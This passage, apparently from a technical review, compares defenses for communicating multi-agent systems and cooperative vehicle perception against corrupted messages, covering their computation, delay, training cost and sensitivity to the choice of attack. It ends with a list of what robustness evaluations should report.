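The type of attack matters more. Suppose an attacker removes one car, which lowers average precision by 3 points, and the agreement check never detects it. An undefended vehicle scores 78.3 in attacked frames. ROBOSAC's random groups of three include the attacker 60 percent of the time, so it scores about 78.0 − 0.6 · 3 = 76.2. By this measure, ROBOSAC would do worse than no defense, however often attacks occurred.

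But average precision counts a missed parked car at the edge of the scene the same as a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and an attacker can choose which one to hide. If each point lost to an attack does ten times as much harm as a point lost to the defense, the original break-even share falls from 8 to about 0.9 percent. Nobody has measured this ratio for these systems, and it could easily be far larger than ten. The share a can also rise, because attackers can strike more often once they find a vehicle without a defense.

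### Thirty-six small networks or seven large ones

The ensemble and ROBOSAC both run a network several times per decision. With ten agents and k = 2, the ensemble needs 36 policy evaluations per step for one agent, or 360 if all ten defend themselves. In its main test, ROBOSAC had a budget of seven detector runs per frame.

Comparing the defenses by number of runs is misleading because some runs take far more computation than others. In InventoryManager, the policy has two hidden layers of 64 units and takes 12 numbers as input, six from the agent's own observation and three from each of two messages. One evaluation takes about 5,000 multiplications, so all 36 take about 180,000. This is a trivial amount of computation, and the evaluations can run in parallel. Seven of ROBOSAC's detector runs, by contrast, nearly fill the 200 milliseconds between frames, even on a powerful graphics card.

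These times also explain why a vehicle would struggle to use the ensemble. With five teammates and k = 2 there are 10 pairs, so running the detector on each pair in turn, at 27 milliseconds per run, would take 270 milliseconds.

ROBOSAC avoids this by stopping at the first group that passes, but its delay then depends on the attacker. If clean groups always pass and tainted groups always fail, a vehicle looking for three honest teammates needs a seventh draw in 5 percent of frames when one of its five teammates is an attacker, and in 53 percent when two are. When ROBOSAC had to check every frame, it took about 70 milliseconds per frame on average, 43 milliseconds longer than a single run with teammates. A car at 100 kilometers per hour travels 1.2 meters in that extra time. In the worst case, the extra delay is about 180 milliseconds, or 5 meters of travel. The average therefore understates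 the delay in frames under attack, where it matters most.

### Training time

ROBOSAC needs no extra training, and the ensemble's policy takes as long to train as an ordinary one. Adversarial training takes much longer. In FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary agents for 500 rounds of 4,000 steps. For adversarial training, they alternated between training the receiver and training the attacker, switching every 200 rounds, and repeated this ten times, for a total of at least 2,000 rounds. In InventoryManager, training the receiver and the attacker took about 30,000 games in total, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary policy.

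ADMAC's reliability estimator adds comparatively little to training. Yu and colleagues trained the policy on about 12 million steps. Five agents produce 20 messages per step between them, so around 15,000 steps would be enough to collect the estimator's 300,000 examples. MA3C is at the other extreme, taking about 14 times as long as ordinary training in Gold Panner.

A designer has to repeat training whenever the team, the task or the message format changes. This may hardly matter for a fleet of identical robots, but it matters more for a defense that has to keep up with new attacks.

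### How the choice of attack changes the result

The gain g is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Standen and colleagues attacked an undefended team whose agents shared their observations in the large traffic game, where each car can only stop or go. The return was −28.2 without an attack. The table shows the return when the attacker acted on about a quarter, half or three quarters of steps.

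| Attack | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, gradient timing | −31.1 | −31.7 | −31.2 |
| Weighted, gradient timing | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 |
| Maximum, gradient timing | −152.2 | −218.4 | −177.6 |
| Untargeted, timed by value gap | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 |

An untargeted attack makes the receiver's preferred action less likely. The maximum attack tries to make the worst action more likely. The weighted attack does this for every action in proportion to how bad it is, by increasing

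L = Σ d(a) log p(a) / Σ d(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a (computed from the estimated values) and d(a) is how far its value falls below that of the best action.

With only two actions, making the best one less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely, so it may seem odd that the untargeted attack did so much less harm. The likely explanation is timing. In the first three rows, the attacker also used the size of the gradient to choose its victim and the steps on which to strike. For two actions, the gradients are

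untargeted: p(worst) · ∇(Q(worst) − Q(best))

weighted: p(best) · ∇(Q(worst) − Q(best)),

where Q is the estimated value of an action. They point in the same direction but differ in size. If the receiver prefers "stop" with a probability of 0.99, the weighted gradient is 99 times as large as the untargeted one. The weighted attack therefore favors moments when the choice is clear and a mistake is costly, while the untargeted attack favors moments when the car is nearly indifferent.

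The last row supports this explanation. That attack was also untargeted, but it struck when the gap between the best and worst values was large. At the highest attack rate, it did more damage than any other attack.

A defense with a return of −35 would look useless against the first attack in the table and excellent against the last. Testing against any single attack is also risky. Standen and colleagues report in the published summary of their work that their attacks were the most harmful in half of 30 scenarios, by an average of 42 percent over existing attacks, while existing attacks did more harm in some of the others. They conclude that robustness tests need strong attacks.

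They tested no defenses, but they suggest that teams with a fixed vocabulary replace each incoming message with the nearest valid one, which would take very little computation. The messages (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, are 2 apart, so this would undo any change smaller than 1. It would not reduce performance when there is no attack, because honest messages are already valid. However, an attacker could still replace one valid message with another.

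### What a test of a defense should report

A minimum list would include:

- clean and attacked performance, both with and without the defense, and the performance of agents trained without messages, all with the variation between training runs;
- the number of agents, the number or probability of corrupted messages, and the defense's settings, such as k;
- the share of honest messages rejected or altered when there is no attack, with a separate figure for information that only one sender had;
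- the average and longest time per decision, the hardware used, and the time available;
- the total training, including the training of attackers;
- results for each attack separately, including at least one attacker optimized against the finished defense.

Most of these figures take little extra work, because researchers already run the tests that produce them. The adaptive attacker takes the most work, since they have to retrain it whenever they change the defense.
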